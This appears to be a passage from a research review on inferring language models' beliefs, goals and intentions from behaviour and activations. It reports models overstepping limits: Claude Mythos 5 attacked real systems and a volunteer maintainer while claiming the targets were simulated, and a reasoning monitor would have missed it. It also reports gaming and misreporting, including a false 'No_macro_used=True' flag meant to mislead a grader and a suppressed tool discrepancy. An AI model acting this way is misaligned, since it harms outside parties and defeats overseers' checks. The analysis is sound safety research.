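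Some results suggest that the ability could matter outside these experiments. Lindsey inserted an out-of-place word, such as "bread", into Claude's response and then asked whether Claude had meant to say it. Claude normally called the word an accident, but it tended to accept the word as intended if Lindsey had also injected the concept into its earlier activations. Claude apparently consulted those activations, although nobody had mentioned injected thoughts. *Interventional Training Reduces Causal Bypass in In-Context Introspection* (2026) reports that, in models trained to describe simple signals arising in their own activations, the components that detect anomalies also help to report those signals. Both findings concern states that researchers could measure or change, so they show where natural reports might be accurate but don't confirm any particular report.

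### Feelings and experience

The models in these experiments often said more than anyone could check. Claude described one injected concept as "overly intense", and in other trials it claimed to have an emotional response. The injection record confirms only which concept was injected. Lindsey leaves the models' other descriptions unverified and suggests that they may be embellishment.

A change in such reports after an injection doesn't verify them either. At one setting, Lederman and Mahowald's injections led Qwen to say 29 percent of the time that it felt as though it had hands, even though the injected change had nothing to do with hands.

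Denials have the same weakness. *Consciousness with the Serial Numbers Filed Off* (2026) argues that a model's denial of having experiences may reflect training to deny them, and that current tests cannot show whether it does. Training can suppress true reports of other states. *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* reports that removing the direction in Gemma's activations associated with refusing requests raised its detection of injected concepts from 10.8 to 63.8 percent, and its false alarms from 0 to 7.3 percent. The researchers could measure both rates because they knew when they had injected a concept. If the same change made a model report more feelings, nobody would know how many of the new reports were false.

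## What would show that a model believes something it does not say?

If a model hides a belief or never puts it into words, an auditor has no report to check and needs other evidence. The relevant evidence depends on what it means to say that the model has the belief. "The model believes this is a test" could mean that the model has an internal state that represents being tested, that it is disposed to act as if it were being tested, or both, with the state causing the behaviour.

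The state and the disposition can each occur without the other. A model may register that a prompt looks like a test question, much as it registers that the prompt is in French, without behaving any differently. A model that is very careful in every conversation behaves as it would in a test, though it may not represent any of those conversations as a test.

### Four conditions for a belief

Herrmann and Levinstein (2024), in *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, propose four conditions for treating an internal state as a belief:

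- Accuracy: across many statements that the model is in a position to judge, the state mostly matches the facts.
- Coherence: the state respects logic, so the model doesn't represent both a statement and its negation as true.
- Uniformity: the same kind of state does this job across different subjects.
- Use: the state affects what the model does.

Meeting any one condition alone is not enough to show belief. A state that tracked what most people think would be accurate about ordinary facts, and a probe can find accurate information that the model never uses. If the belief in question is a suspicion of being tested, the state would be accurate if it were stronger in tests than in real use, uniform if the same state appeared in coding tests and in ethical dilemmas, and used if changing it changed the model's behaviour.

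Belief also comes in degrees. Chalmers's *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence* proposes, as a goal for researchers, "thought logging", a running record of a system's attitudes to propositions, with entries such as "this is a test, probability 0.3". A detection rate does not measure this probability. If a tool detects suspicion in 30 percent of transcripts, the model may have been certain it was being tested in those transcripts and unsuspecting in the rest, or mildly suspicious in all of them.

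### Measuring a suspicion of being tested

Researchers call a model's suspicion that it is being tested "evaluation awareness." It matters because a model that behaves well only when it suspects it is being tested will pass the test and may still misbehave afterwards.

To measure whether Claude Opus 4.6 suspected it was being tested, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues looked at how often the natural language autoencoder's descriptions mentioned a test. They could check this measure only indirectly, by changing things that ought to affect the suspicion. They compared transcripts of tests with transcripts of real use, steered the model's activations, and rewrote test prompts to make them more realistic. The descriptions mentioned testing more often for tests than for real use, and less often after the prompts were rewritten.

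The measure flagged 2 of 50 controls. It flagged more than 5 percent of transcripts on 10 of 16 evaluations, and on 7 of those 10 the model never voiced a suspicion. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues treat these rates as relative. They can show that one evaluation arouses more suspicion than another, but a rate of 10 percent doesn't mean that the model suspected a test 10 percent of the time. With only 50 controls, the true rate among controls could be anywhere from about 1 to 13 percent, so a rate just above 5 percent is weak evidence that an evaluation differs from them.

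This is good evidence that the measure responds to something related to testing, though not necessarily to the model's suspicion that it is being tested. Test prompts contain clues, such as tidy scenarios and convenient opportunities to misbehave, and a verbalizer that inferred a test from those clues would produce the same pattern. Steering adds a vector to the model's activations without changing the text, but if the verbalizer then mentions a test, this shows only that it responds to that vector.

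None of these comparisons tests the condition of use. To show that it is met, researchers would have to suppress the state while keeping the prompt the same, and find that the model behaves differently, for instance by taking less care.

### A claim about belief that Anthropic withdrew

On July 30, 2026, Anthropic disclosed that Claude models had gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems during cybersecurity tests. According to their prompts, the models had no internet access, but a configuration error had left them connected. Anthropic said at the time that the models appeared to have attacked real targets because they believed the targets were part of the simulation. It based this on the models' chains of thought, which regularly included that claim.

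In September, after more experiments, Anthropic withdrew this inference. It wrote that it should have avoided "such strong claims about what Claude believed" based only on what Claude said.

In the most serious case, Claude Mythos 5 published harmful software, which 15 outside systems installed, and then entered one company's live database. Anthropic thinks all 15 systems belonged to security companies that install new software to inspect it. The model took more than 1,800 actions, and for most of that time it wrote in its reasoning that the internet was simulated. Those statements can be read in four ways, and we would expect different things under each.

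| Reading | What we would expect |
|---|---|
| False belief: the model made an honest mistake | As evidence that the targets are real accumulates, its statements and actions both change |
| Biased belief: the model was sincere, but its wish to finish the task shaped its conclusion | It explains the evidence away, but judges the same evidence correctly when no task depends on the answer |
| Indifference: the model didn't care whether the targets were real | Evidence may change what it says but not what it does |
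| Insincere statement: the model represented the targets as real and wrote that they were simulated | Its activations contradict its words, or it answers differently when it thinks nobody is watching |

The readings can overlap. A model could hold a biased belief and also care little whether it was true.

### The same evidence in and out of context

Anthropic showed separate copies of Mythos 5 each tool output from the incident, without the rest of the transcript, and asked whether it came from a real or a simulated system. The copies classified 79 percent of the outputs as real. During the incident, the model's reasoning clearly treated the evidence as a sign of the real internet in three cases, about 1 percent of actions. It described the output as part of the simulation in 72 percent of actions and didn't address the question in 27 percent.

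So the model could recognise the evidence, but the two percentages aren't quite comparable. The copies had to answer a question that the original model could ignore. The original model's prompt also stated that it had no internet access, information the copies lacked. A sensible person who trusted that statement would also have read many of the outputs as simulated.

That excuse weakens as evidence accumulates. Suppose someone starts out 99 to 1 in favour of a simulation, and each new output is twice as likely to come from the real internet. After seven independent outputs, the odds are

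99 : 2⁷ = 99 : 128,

which favours the real internet. The outputs weren't fully independent, because a perfect replica of the internet would explain all of them at once. But such a replica would be an extraordinary thing to build for one exercise, and Mythos 5 never tested systematically for it.

Anthropic paused the transcript at many points and asked the model whether its actions might affect real systems. Shortly after the model had committed to its plan, it acknowledged this possibility in about 88 percent of answers. The figure had fallen to about 15 percent by action 250, and was close to zero by the time the model published the software. An honest mistake should have become harder to sustain over this period, so the model should have acknowledged the possibility more often.

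When the record of a task grows too long for a model to read at once, the software replaces the older part with a summary, a step called compaction. After the second compaction, the rate of acknowledgement jumped from near zero to about 40 percent, although nothing outside the record had changed. This suggests that the model's own earlier text had helped keep the rate low.

### Cues that changed the words but not the actions

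To find out whether the stated belief mattered, Anthropic went back to two points in the transcript, added evidence that the internet was real or that it was simulated, and let the model continue for five turns. These were the results at the second point, where the model was about to commit itself to its plan:

| Evidence added | Says the target may be real | Acts outside the test network |
|---|---|---|
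| None | about 11% | about 45% |
| Signs that it is real | 88% | about 45% |
| Signs that it is simulated | almost never | about 45% |

The model's words depended on the evidence far more than its actions did. In one continuation, it described its target as apparently real, "or a very complete simulation", and proceeded anyway. Anthropic also found five places in the original transcript where the model noted that its next step would work whether or not the environment was real, though it was not considering a harmful action at any of them.

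Another experiment is evidence that the model had some concern about whether its targets were real, although its behavior here looks like indifference. Anthropic added a line stating unambiguously that the system was live on the public internet and was not a replica. The model then never continued by its original route, and in 22 percent of continuations it looked for a simulated way to carry out the same plan. It would have had no reason to look for one if it didn't care whether its targets were real.

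A simple model of the decision accounts for both results. Let p be the probability that the model gives to the target being real, B the value it places on finishing the task, and H the cost it assigns to harming a real target. It proceeds if

B > pH, or equivalently p < B/H.

Suppose B/H is 0.8. Evidence that raises p from 0.05 to 0.5 will change what the model says about the target but not what it does. A notice that raises p to 0.99 will stop the model. On this account, the model has a belief and uses it, but it accepts an alarming risk of harming real people, a tendency Anthropic calls recklessness.

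The account doesn't explain how the model responded when Anthropic inserted a message limiting it to the systems named in its task. The model stopped 90 percent of the time when the message came immediately before its next action, 55 percent with one turn in between, and 40 percent with three. The message was still in the text the model read, and nothing had contradicted it. Here the model's behaviour depended on how recently it had read the message, which a stable belief weighed against a fixed threshold would not predict.

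### When a belief does guide the action

The same kind of experiment gave a clearer result for Claude Opus 4.7, which attacked a real company with nearly the same name as the fictional target. The model wrote openly that the site was real. When Anthropic asked, it said 89 percent of the time that the company was real and 75 percent of the time that it had permission to access the system. Evidence that the company was a long-established business barely changed how often the model continued (69 percent before, 67 percent after). A notice on the site that access was not permitted lowered the rate to 23 percent, and in most of the remaining cases the model only read from the system. A forceful note from the operator lowered the rate to zero.

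In these results, whether the model had permission affected its actions, but whether the company was real did not. Even so, saying that the model "believed that it had permission" may overstate how much it thought about the matter. It seems to have taken permission for granted until someone raised the subject. The model questioned its permission in only 1.5 percent of reruns, but when Anthropic asked who had granted it, the model conceded every time that its actions were not permitted.

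An internal research model, about as capable as Mythos 5, shows a third pattern, in which what its reasoning asserted made a large difference to what it did. The model spent roughly 50,000 tokens investigating whether the internet was real and wrongly concluded that it was a replica. It later recognised a real company and stopped attacking it, but it stopped in only 5.5 percent of reruns from that point. It stopped every time when Anthropic began its reasoning with a statement that the situation was real, and never when the opening statement was that the internet was simulated.

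Anthropic reran the transcript with an added instruction that allowed the model to end a broken task without penalty. Every time, the model gave up within four turns of its original target shutting down. This suggests that its conclusion about the replica depended partly on having no other way to finish.

### Private answers and internal signals

Evidence that Mythos 5 was insincere would have to show a difference between what it represented internally and what it wrote. When Anthropic asked the model about possible harm, it acknowledged the possibility 13 percent of the time, and this rose to 27 percent when Anthropic described the question as a private note that the model's operators would not read.

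Anthropic takes this as a sign that the model suppresses its concerns when it communicates with people. The effect shows that the model's answers depended on something other than the evidence about its targets. But the promise of privacy may have suggested to the model that there was something to confess, which could make the private answers less accurate than the others. Even in private, the model did not acknowledge possible harm in 73 percent of answers.

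The model sometimes contradicted itself when Anthropic asked follow-up questions. In cases where it admitted a small chance of harm and Anthropic asked why it was continuing, it said 56 percent of the time that it was certain everything was simulated, and 7 percent of the time it stopped or limited what it was doing. In one exchange it gave a 5 percent probability that the target was real, then called that a lazy hedge and lowered it to 1 or 2 percent. Anthropic concludes that at least one of two contradictory answers can't be an honest report of the model's beliefs. That follows only if the belief didn't change between questions. The model may have had no settled probability and produced a new figure each time.

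Anthropic then examined the activations with two tools. The template lens, or T-lens, measures how closely an activation resembles the average activation before a particular word. In sentences that described the environment as simulated, activations resembled those before words such as "probably" and "perhaps" at 11.6 percent of positions, compared with 8.2 percent in similar control sentences. The second tool, a natural language autoencoder, described the environment as real at 44 of the 234 actions where the model explicitly referred to it as simulated, though the model didn't question the simulation in nearby text.

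Both signals are weak evidence of unspoken doubt. The T-lens difference is 3.4 percentage points. The autoencoder can confabulate, and some of its descriptions have another explanation. For example, when the model wrote that it had reached a simulated payment page, the autoencoder described the page as real. The page was on the real internet, so the verbalizer could have inferred this from the page's content rather than from any belief of the model's. To interpret the 44 cases, we would need to know how often the descriptions also contradict the model when it correctly says it is in a convincing simulation.

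The descriptions also contained accusations of rationalising. In 103 of 2,430 answers that called the actions harmless and the environment simulated, they repeatedly used phrases such as "building a justification for continuing". Anthropic suggests that the phrase may simply describe the text, because the model was writing an argument that the environment was simulated, and it would probably have continued with the task.

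For the internal research model, Anthropic compared answers of this sort with answers in which the model accepted that its targets were real and stopped. The rationalising signal appeared reliably in 10 of 210 such answers and in none of those in which the model stopped. This doesn't exclude the benign reading, because the answers in which the model stopped contained no argument for continuing that a description could report. A better control would be a model that argues, correctly, that it is in a simulation and then continues.

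### A second incident and a second team

In another set of tests in July 2026, Mythos 5 again acted against real people. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, had deliberately given models internet access during a cybersecurity exercise. AISI counted 19 unsanctioned actions across 10 of 122 runs, and Mythos 5 took 17 of those actions. In the worst case, it tried to get a volunteer software maintainer, who had nothing to do with the exercise, to accept harmful code. It called the people it was targeting "personas".

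Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, examined whether the model's statements about the maintainer explained what it did. They took a compaction summary from just before the model submitted the code and removed wording that misleadingly described people as simulated. They then added up to 16 pieces of information indicating that the maintainer was a real, unrelated person and that the internet was real. They let the model continue from each edited summary for up to 50 turns with simulated tools. Separately, they asked it direct questions about the situation.

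After about four additions, Mythos 5 said more often than not that an attack would harm a real person and was out of scope. With all 16 additions, it still continued in all 25 runs. When the researchers also added a section headed "DO NOT ATTACK", it continued in 3 of 25. They counted preparing an attack as continuing, so the model did not necessarily complete a harmful action each time.

Five of the six other models in this comparison also frequently continued under conditions where, when asked, they said an attack would harm real people. The result depends partly on the question. When Järviniemi and colleagues asked only whether the maintainer was real, just three models, including Mythos 5, showed a clear gap between their answers and their actions.

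Mythos 5's answers and actions came from separate runs, and asking a model about harm makes it consider harm. The answers therefore don't establish that Mythos 5 knew the maintainer was real when it attacked. Depending on the model, 11 to 57 percent of the runs with an attack contained any explicit reasoning about harm to real people or systems. In the other runs, the model may have been able to work out that the attack was harmful but never done so. By Herrmann and Levinstein's conditions, this would be information that the model had available but did not use.

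Järviniemi and colleagues also listed 15 bad arguments that models gave when asked whether the maintainer was real. In 90 percent of its answers, Mythos 5 cited a file of instructions for an AI coding assistant as a sign that the maintainer was simulated, although many human programmers keep such a file. It also argued that the exercise must have a solution, so the maintainer must be part of it, which assumes what it sets out to prove. Mythos 5 gave more bad arguments than less capable Claude models, so lack of ability doesn't explain them. All the bad arguments supported the conclusion that allowed the model to continue, which the researchers take as evidence of "motivated reasoning".

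Their conclusion is plausible, but the one-sidedness is weaker evidence than it looks. The maintainer was real, so the model had good arguments available for saying so and mostly bad ones for denying it. A fairer test would reverse the incentive by letting the model finish its task only if it treated a simulated person as real. Motivated reasoning should then produce bad arguments that the person was real.

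### Where the investigations agree and differ

In both incidents, Mythos 5's statements about its targets became less accurate over time. Anthropic saw this when it paused the original transcript. Järviniemi and colleagues saw it when they questioned the model after every turn of runs that began with all 16 additions. As the task continued, the model said more often that the maintainer was simulated, though nothing in the evidence supported the change.

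The studies got different results when they gave the model clear information. One line stopped Anthropic's model from continuing by its original route, while 16 additions did not stop AISI's model. Anthropic put its line in the most recent output and ran the model for a few turns, but AISI put its additions in a summary that could be 50 turns old by the end. The effect of Anthropic's message about scope faded, which suggests that the distance between the information and the model's current turn could alone produce much of the difference. Another difference is that AISI's model had already done a great deal of work on its attack.

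Another possible reason is that AISI's tools were simulated in these follow-up experiments. A model that noticed this would have been right to call the maintainer simulated, regardless of what was in the summary. Järviniemi and colleagues left OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra out of their main comparison for this reason. In a larger set of 100 invented scenarios, GPT-6 Astra stated that its tool results were fabricated in 89 percent of runs. Mythos 5 did so in fewer than 10 percent, so the simulated tools probably don't explain most of its behaviour.

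In the invented scenarios, Mythos 5 tried to deliver harmful code to an outside party in 60 percent of runs, compared with 1 percent for Claude Opus 5 and none for Claude Opus 5.5. But the newer Claude models were also much more likely to suspect that they were being tested on whether they behave as intended, which complicates the comparison. Mythos 5 raised that possibility in only 2 percent of runs, although when asked afterwards it identified the scenario's purpose in 45 percent of its answers.

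Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) also examined the second incident and was published on the same day as AISI's analysis. According to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026), both organisations found Mythos 5 the most aggressive model tested and its successors much less so. Anthropic suggests that better alignment training may have contributed to the improvement, while AISI says it can't rule out that the newer models behaved well because they recognised the test. Until someone can measure and change how strongly the models suspect they are being tested, the falling attack rates are consistent with either explanation.

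### Which readings survive

A simple false belief doesn't explain Mythos 5's behaviour well. The model could recognise most of the evidence when it saw each piece alone, and it acknowledged the risk less often as the evidence grew. The prompt's false statement about internet access may explain how the mistake began, but it doesn't explain why the model later became more certain.

Biased belief explains more of the results, including the bad arguments and the difference between judgements made in and out of context. But the experiments don't fully justify calling it a "belief". Outside the clearest cases, the model changed what it said about its targets without changing how it acted, so the internal state that produced the statements may not have been the one that guided the attack.

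The unambiguous notice in Anthropic's experiment had an effect, which conflicts with complete indifference. A model could still be indifferent to anything short of certainty, and it could hold a biased belief as well. It could also be insincere, but the evidence for this is mainly the private answers and the faint signals in the activations, all of which have other explanations.

Anthropic found that a new monitor that reads models' reasoning would have missed the Mythos 5 incident, because the reasoning led the monitor to conclude that no real harm was taking place. A tool that could read the model's internal representations might have caught the attack if the model was insincere. But if the model believed its own reasoning, the tool would have found the same false conclusion that the monitor reached.

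An experiment could help to separate the two. Researchers would first look for an internal state that distinguishes real systems from simulated ones in conversations where the model gains nothing from either answer, and check that it works across many subjects. They would then check that state at the moments during the incident when the model wrote that its targets were simulated. If it indicated "real", they could change it to "simulated", leave the text alone and see whether the model attacked more often. An increase would mean that the model had been using a representation that contradicted what it wrote. The researchers might also find no state that behaves consistently in both settings, in which case none of the four readings would describe the model well.

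## Can any evidence establish a model's goals or intentions?

Even knowing everything Mythos 5 believed about its targets would not establish what it was trying to achieve. Researchers can compare a belief with the fact it is supposed to match, such as whether a target is real, but a goal doesn't have to match any fact. They therefore infer goals mainly from what a model does, and the same actions can fit many goals.

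### Opposite goals, same choices

Suppose a coding model is given many choices between a secure program and an insecure one, and always picks the secure one. It would make these choices if it wanted secure code and chose well, if it wanted insecure code and chose as badly as possible, or if it had a habit of picking secure programs and wanted nothing.

| Explanation | Value of secure program | Value of insecure program | Rule for choosing | Choice |
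|---|---|---|---|---|
| Competent helper | 1 | 0 | Take the highest value | Secure |
| Incompetent saboteur | −1 | 0 | Take the lowest value | Secure |
| Habit | 0 | 0 | Always take the secure one | Secure |

Offering more options doesn't distinguish the helper from the saboteur. Suppose we add a partly secure program, which the helper values at 0.5 and the saboteur at −0.5. Both models pick the secure program when all three are available, and the partly secure one when the secure one is removed.

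Inverse reinforcement learning is the attempt to work out an agent's rewards from its behaviour. *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* (Ng and Russell, 2000) assumes that the agent chooses perfectly, which rules out a saboteur that acts against its own rewards. Even then, many reward functions can make the same behaviour optimal. A function that rewards every outcome equally always does, because no choice is then a mistake. Ng and Russell suggested preferring the function under which the observed behaviour beats the alternatives by the widest margin, which is a sensible rule of thumb but not evidence about what the agent wants.

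Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, dropped the assumption of perfect choice. They describe an agent by a reward function R and a planner p, which turns rewards into behaviour. For any behaviour and any reward function, some planner connects the two. The saboteur is an example of a general trick. If −p is the planner that treats every reward as its opposite, then

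(−p)(−R) = p(R).

Reversing both the goal and the way of pursuing it leaves the behaviour unchanged in every situation.

When theories fit the data equally well, scientists often choose the simplest. Armstrong and Mindermann measured simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that specifies both the planner and the rewards. By this measure the saboteur is about as simple as the helper, since it needs only two extra minus signs. Explaining the behaviour as habit is simpler still, because the program only has to list the behaviour. A realistic account of a person would be longer, because it would have to specify, for example, how strongly an irrelevant number sways what that person will pay for wine, and why the effect is stronger for chocolate. A preference for simplicity could therefore lead us to explanations with no real goal in them. The argument assumes a reasonable choice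 of programming language. The claim that realistic accounts are longer is a conjecture, but the comparison between the saboteur and the helper doesn't depend on it.

### What can narrow the choice

Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that to infer what an agent wants, we need assumptions about what agents tend to want or how well they choose, and that we can't get these assumptions from observation alone. People must share such assumptions, because they often agree about what other people want.

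We can reasonably assume that the coding model is competent, and we can find some support for this by asking it which program is secure and instructing it to produce an insecure one. If it succeeds at both, the saboteur explanation requires it to fail only when it pursues its own goal, which would be strange. The assumption is riskier if a model may be failing on purpose, because a wrong answer given to appear weak looks the same as an honest mistake.

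In *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021) showed that the ambiguity about an agent's rewards disappears if we can watch it pursue the same rewards in sufficiently different environments, or with two different levels of patience about future rewards. Their result applies to agents that favour better options but choose with some randomness.

The video game CoinRun shows why variety matters. In the standard version, the coin is always at the right-hand end of the level, so an agent that runs to the right might want the coin or just to reach the end. *The Reasons that Agents Act* (Ward, MacDermott and colleagues, 2024) discusses an experiment in which researchers moved the coin. Agents trained on the standard version ignored the coin and ran to the end, while agents trained with coins in many places went to the coin. These results distinguish the two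 goals if we assume that the agents are competent. They can't rule out an agent that has reversed rewards and deliberately minimizes them, because it would take the same route through every level.

Checking the training record would not have given the right answer either, because the designers had meant the agent to collect coins. Similarly, the training record for a model organism proves which objective researchers tried to teach it, but not that the model now pursues that objective.

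Looking inside the network could rule out some explanations. A network might store a habit as a direct link between recognising secure code and choosing it, while a helper would have to score the options and compare them. A saboteur's network might first rank the secure program lowest and then reverse the ranking. Investigators who found that reversal would still have to decide which ranking reflects the model's goal. Several accounts of the mechanism might also fit the network equally well, as they did for the small networks that computed XOR.

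### Intention as a counterfactual

Ward and colleagues make intention easier to test by asking about one outcome at a time. They define an agent as intending an outcome if some other action would have been just as good for the agent, had that action also been certain to bring about the outcome. For example, Alice waters her plants but wouldn't bother if they were certain to grow anyway, so she intends to make them grow.

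In symbols, for an agent that took action a when it could have taken b, the outcome is intended if

U(a) ≤ U(b, with the outcome guaranteed),

where U is the agent's expected utility. Suppose Bob burns down his garage, which is worth 60, to collect 100 in insurance, and the fire also destroys Alice's car. Burning the garage gains him 40 and leaving it alone gains him nothing. If he could have the insurance money without a fire, leaving the garage alone would be worth 100, so he intended to get the money. If we guarantee only that Alice's car will be destroyed, leaving the garage alone is still worth nothing to him. He foresaw the damage to the car but did not intend it.

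When an agent has several reasons to act, guaranteeing one outcome may not change what it does. Suppose Alice gives money to charity because it helps people, impresses her friends and lowers her taxes. Each benefit is worth 4 to her, and the donation costs 7. If she gets one benefit whether or not she donates, the other two are still worth 8, so she donates. If two are guaranteed, donating gains her only 4, so she stops. The definition therefore looks for the smallest sets of outcomes that, if guaranteed, would remove the agent's reason to act. Each of the three benefits belongs to such a set, but the charity's newsletter, a side effect of donating, does not.

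We rarely know a model's utilities, so Ward and colleagues also give a behavioural version, which tests whether the model acts differently when the outcome is guaranteed. They prove that the two versions agree if the agent always responds optimally to changes and alters its behaviour only to gain utility. Without such conditions, the behavioural version is very permissive. A thermostat would count as intending to warm the room, because it stops heating when something else keeps the room warm.

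In a behavioural test of intention, a user who thought he was having a heart attack asked GPT-4 whether to chew some aspirin. GPT-4 told him to seek emergency help and not to treat himself. When he added that an ambulance was already on its way, it recommended the aspirin. This change is evidence that GPT-4's first answer was meant to get him to call for help.

Another test shows how the method can go wrong when an edit changes more than the outcome. GPT-4 translated French instructions for making an explosive, but refused when the user added that he already knew how to make it. Taken literally, the test implies that GPT-4 had intended to teach him. A better explanation is that the added sentence named the explosive, which either led GPT-4 to identify what it was translating or made it give more weight to avoiding harm.

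### Did the model mean to fool its grader?

During training, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview had to complete a task without using macros, which are named pieces of code that expand into longer ones. It used a macro anyway and defined the variable No_macro_used=True at the top of its script. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues report that the autoencoder described the variable as a way to mislead a grader. The model's written output did not mention this purpose.

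To test whether the model wrote the variable to get a clean record, researchers could compare two prompts:

- Open outcome: "An automatic check records whether each script is free of macros."
- Guaranteed outcome: "The automatic check is out of order and records every script as free of macros."

Both sentences mention macros and the check, so they draw equal attention to the rule. If the model wrote the variable to get a clean record, it should write it less often when a clean record is guaranteed. A drop from 24 of 30 runs without the guarantee to 6 of 30 with it would support the claim. If the model still wrote the variable in 23 of 30 runs with the guarantee, that would look more like a habit of labelling scripts.

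The experimenters would also have to keep the task, the rule and the difficulty of following it the same. The script would have to contain the macro each time, because the variable is a false statement only if the macro is there. Comparing only the scripts with macros isn't enough, since the guarantee may change how often the model uses them. The experimenters could instead supply the same finished script each time and let the model write the opening lines, though it would then be describing a macro it hadn't chosen to use. They would also need to check that the model believed the guarantee and didn't take a broken check as a sign that it was being tested.

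A null result would be ambiguous if the model also wanted to impress a human reader, just as Alice still donated when one benefit was guaranteed. A positive result would show that the model was aiming at a clean record, but not that it had considered what the grader would believe, because it might only have learned that variables like this raise scores.

### Goals as useful predictions

The philosopher Daniel Dennett proposed that to have a goal is just to be a system whose behaviour we can usefully predict by treating it as having beliefs and goals. He called this way of predicting behaviour the *intentional stance*. The helper and saboteur descriptions predict the same choices, so on this view no hidden fact separates them, and we use the more convenient one.

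MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, turn this idea into a number. Imagine a mouse in the middle of a corridor, with cheese to its left or right. The measure compares a prediction that assumes the mouse wants the cheese, but sometimes makes mistakes, with a prediction that it moves at random:

score = average of [log P(move | wants cheese) − log P(move | random)].

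The first prediction uses whatever error rate fits the mouse best. If the mouse moves towards the cheese 80 percent of the time, the score is

(0.8 log 0.8 + 0.2 log 0.2) − log 0.5 ≈ −0.50 + 0.69 = 0.19.

A mouse that always moves towards the cheese scores 0.69, the maximum for one choice between two options. A mouse that moves away from the cheese 80 percent of the time scores 0.19, the same as one that moves towards it 80 percent of the time, because their behaviour is equally predictable from the position of the cheese. MacDermott and colleagues note that the score could be made negative for an agent that does worse than chance. That would match our intuitions, but it would assume that agents are competent.

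The score also depends on which outcomes we ask about. Any agent without randomness gets the maximum score for the goal of doing exactly what it does. Measuring how strongly a language model pursues the goal of producing its own text would therefore tell us little.

Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, measure something else, how fully a model uses its abilities to pursue a goal that someone has given it:

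goal-directedness = (actual result − random result) / (best result its abilities allow − random result).

Suppose random choices would produce a 15 cm tower and the model is able to build an 18 cm one. If it builds a 17 cm tower, it scores two thirds. Because the score is relative to the model's ability, a weak model that does its best can get full marks.

In one task, run in March and April 2025, models had to build the tallest tower they could from two blocks, using noisy measurements of each block's height. All of them measured each block fewer times than when they only had to estimate a height. In a related task, Gemini 1.5 Pro measured each block once, wrote that it should probably measure several times, and carried on without doing so. Telling a model to "really go for it" only partly improved its results.

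A low score doesn't show that a model lacks goals, because the model may be pursuing another one. Everitt and colleagues point out that developers may have trained these models to give short answers and finish promptly, which conflicts with careful measurement. They assess only the goal in the prompt, so their method can't reveal a goal that nobody gave the model.

Rajcic and Søgaard (2025), in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, conclude that no measure of goal-directedness is objective. They give the example of a mouse in a corridor, which might want a particular piece of cheese, any cheese or just to stop being hungry, and might or might not still want the cheese if it could only eat it tomorrow. These are different goals, but the mouse's behaviour fits all of them. They think a goal-directedness score measures how well a formal model fits a system, rather than how much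 the system wants something.

The score of 0.19 is not arbitrary, though they are right that it doesn't measure how much a model wants something. Once we choose an outcome and a set of situations, how well the goal predicts behaviour is a matter of fact. Auditors also often care about fairly coarse outcomes, such as whether a model tries to avoid shutdown.

In an audit, the intentional stance has a more practical problem because auditors may not be able to observe the model in the situations they need to predict. The assumption that the CoinRun agent's goal was to get the coin predicted its behaviour very well until someone moved the coin. Dennett's followers can reply that a useful assumption must also predict behaviour in the new levels. But if a model behaves well because it recognises a test, auditors have not seen how it behaves when it doesn't recognise one.

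### Goals as causes inside the model

A realist about goals thinks that a model has a goal if some state inside it represents an outcome and helps produce behaviour that brings the outcome about. On this view, predicting a model's behaviour isn't enough to establish its goals, because two models that behave identically could have different ones.

*A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (Arghal, Chen and colleagues, 2026) combined behavioural tests with probes of a model's activations. The agent, GPT-OSS-20B, moved through a grid with walls towards a marked square. It made more mistakes on larger grids and grids with more walls, but rotating or mirroring a grid made no significant difference.

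The probes recovered a rough map of the grid from the activations, including the approximate positions of the agent and the marked square. The agent's moves were broadly consistent with this map. The map helps distinguish a strange goal from a mistaken belief, because an agent that heads for the wrong square may be going where its internal map places the marked square.

The probes don't show that the agent wanted to reach the square. The prompt specified the destination, and a network could represent the position of a trap in the same way. A stronger test would change the represented position of the goal without changing the prompt, then check whether the agent headed for the new position.

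The researchers also put a key in some grids that had no door to unlock. The agent picked up the useless key in 17 percent of runs. Of its moves, 97.2 percent were optimal, and 75 percent of the rest went towards the key. In another set of grids, two routes were equally short and one contained a useless key. The agent picked up that key in 67.3 percent of runs.

Assuming that the agent has a minor goal of collecting keys would improve our predictions of its behavior, so on Dennett's view it has that goal to some extent. A realist would want to know whether the network represents the key as something worth having, or whether it has learned from text about games to continue a story about a key by picking it up. Arghal and colleagues have not settled this, but experiments on the network's activations could address it.

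### Deception that appears only at the answer

If intentions are internal causes, when a state appears is evidence about intent, because a plan to deceive has to exist before the deception it causes. This timing matters for the arithmetic problem in which a rigged tool returned 492 and Claude Opus 4.6 reported the correct answer, 491, without mentioning the conflict.

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found references to deception in the autoencoder's descriptions only at the token where the model misreported the result, not earlier. They conclude that the model was registering the discrepancy rather than planning to deceive. The attribution graphs suggested that the model misreported the result because a feature for numbers ending in 91, from its own earlier calculation, outweighed one for numbers ending in 92.

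This argument is stronger because a language model computes the activation for a token only after the program running it has added that token to the text. So whatever the autoencoder detected at the reported answer came too late to cause the choice of 491. It could still have affected what the model wrote next, including its failure to mention the tool. Karvonen and colleagues warn more generally that a representation of past deception may be very different from an intention to deceive.

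How much the earlier silence counts against a plan depends on how often the autoencoder would have revealed one. Suppose we start with even odds that the model had a plan, and that the autoencoder never reports a plan that isn't there. If it would reveal a real plan 60 percent of the time, finding nothing lowers the probability of a plan from 50 to

0.4 / (0.4 + 1) ≈ 29 percent.

If the autoencoder would reveal a plan only 10 percent of the time, the probability that there was one falls just to 47 percent. Nobody knows the real rate. The autoencoder read a single layer, and a plan might have been present at another. The model might also have decided to conceal the discrepancy only after it had written 491.

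The verbalizer may have mentioned deception only because the text contained 492 followed by 491. It could have inferred from those numbers that the report was false, without detecting any such judgement in the model. The system prompt also makes the case harder to interpret, because it included both an instruction to report results accurately and a statement that users could not see the tool's output for security reasons.

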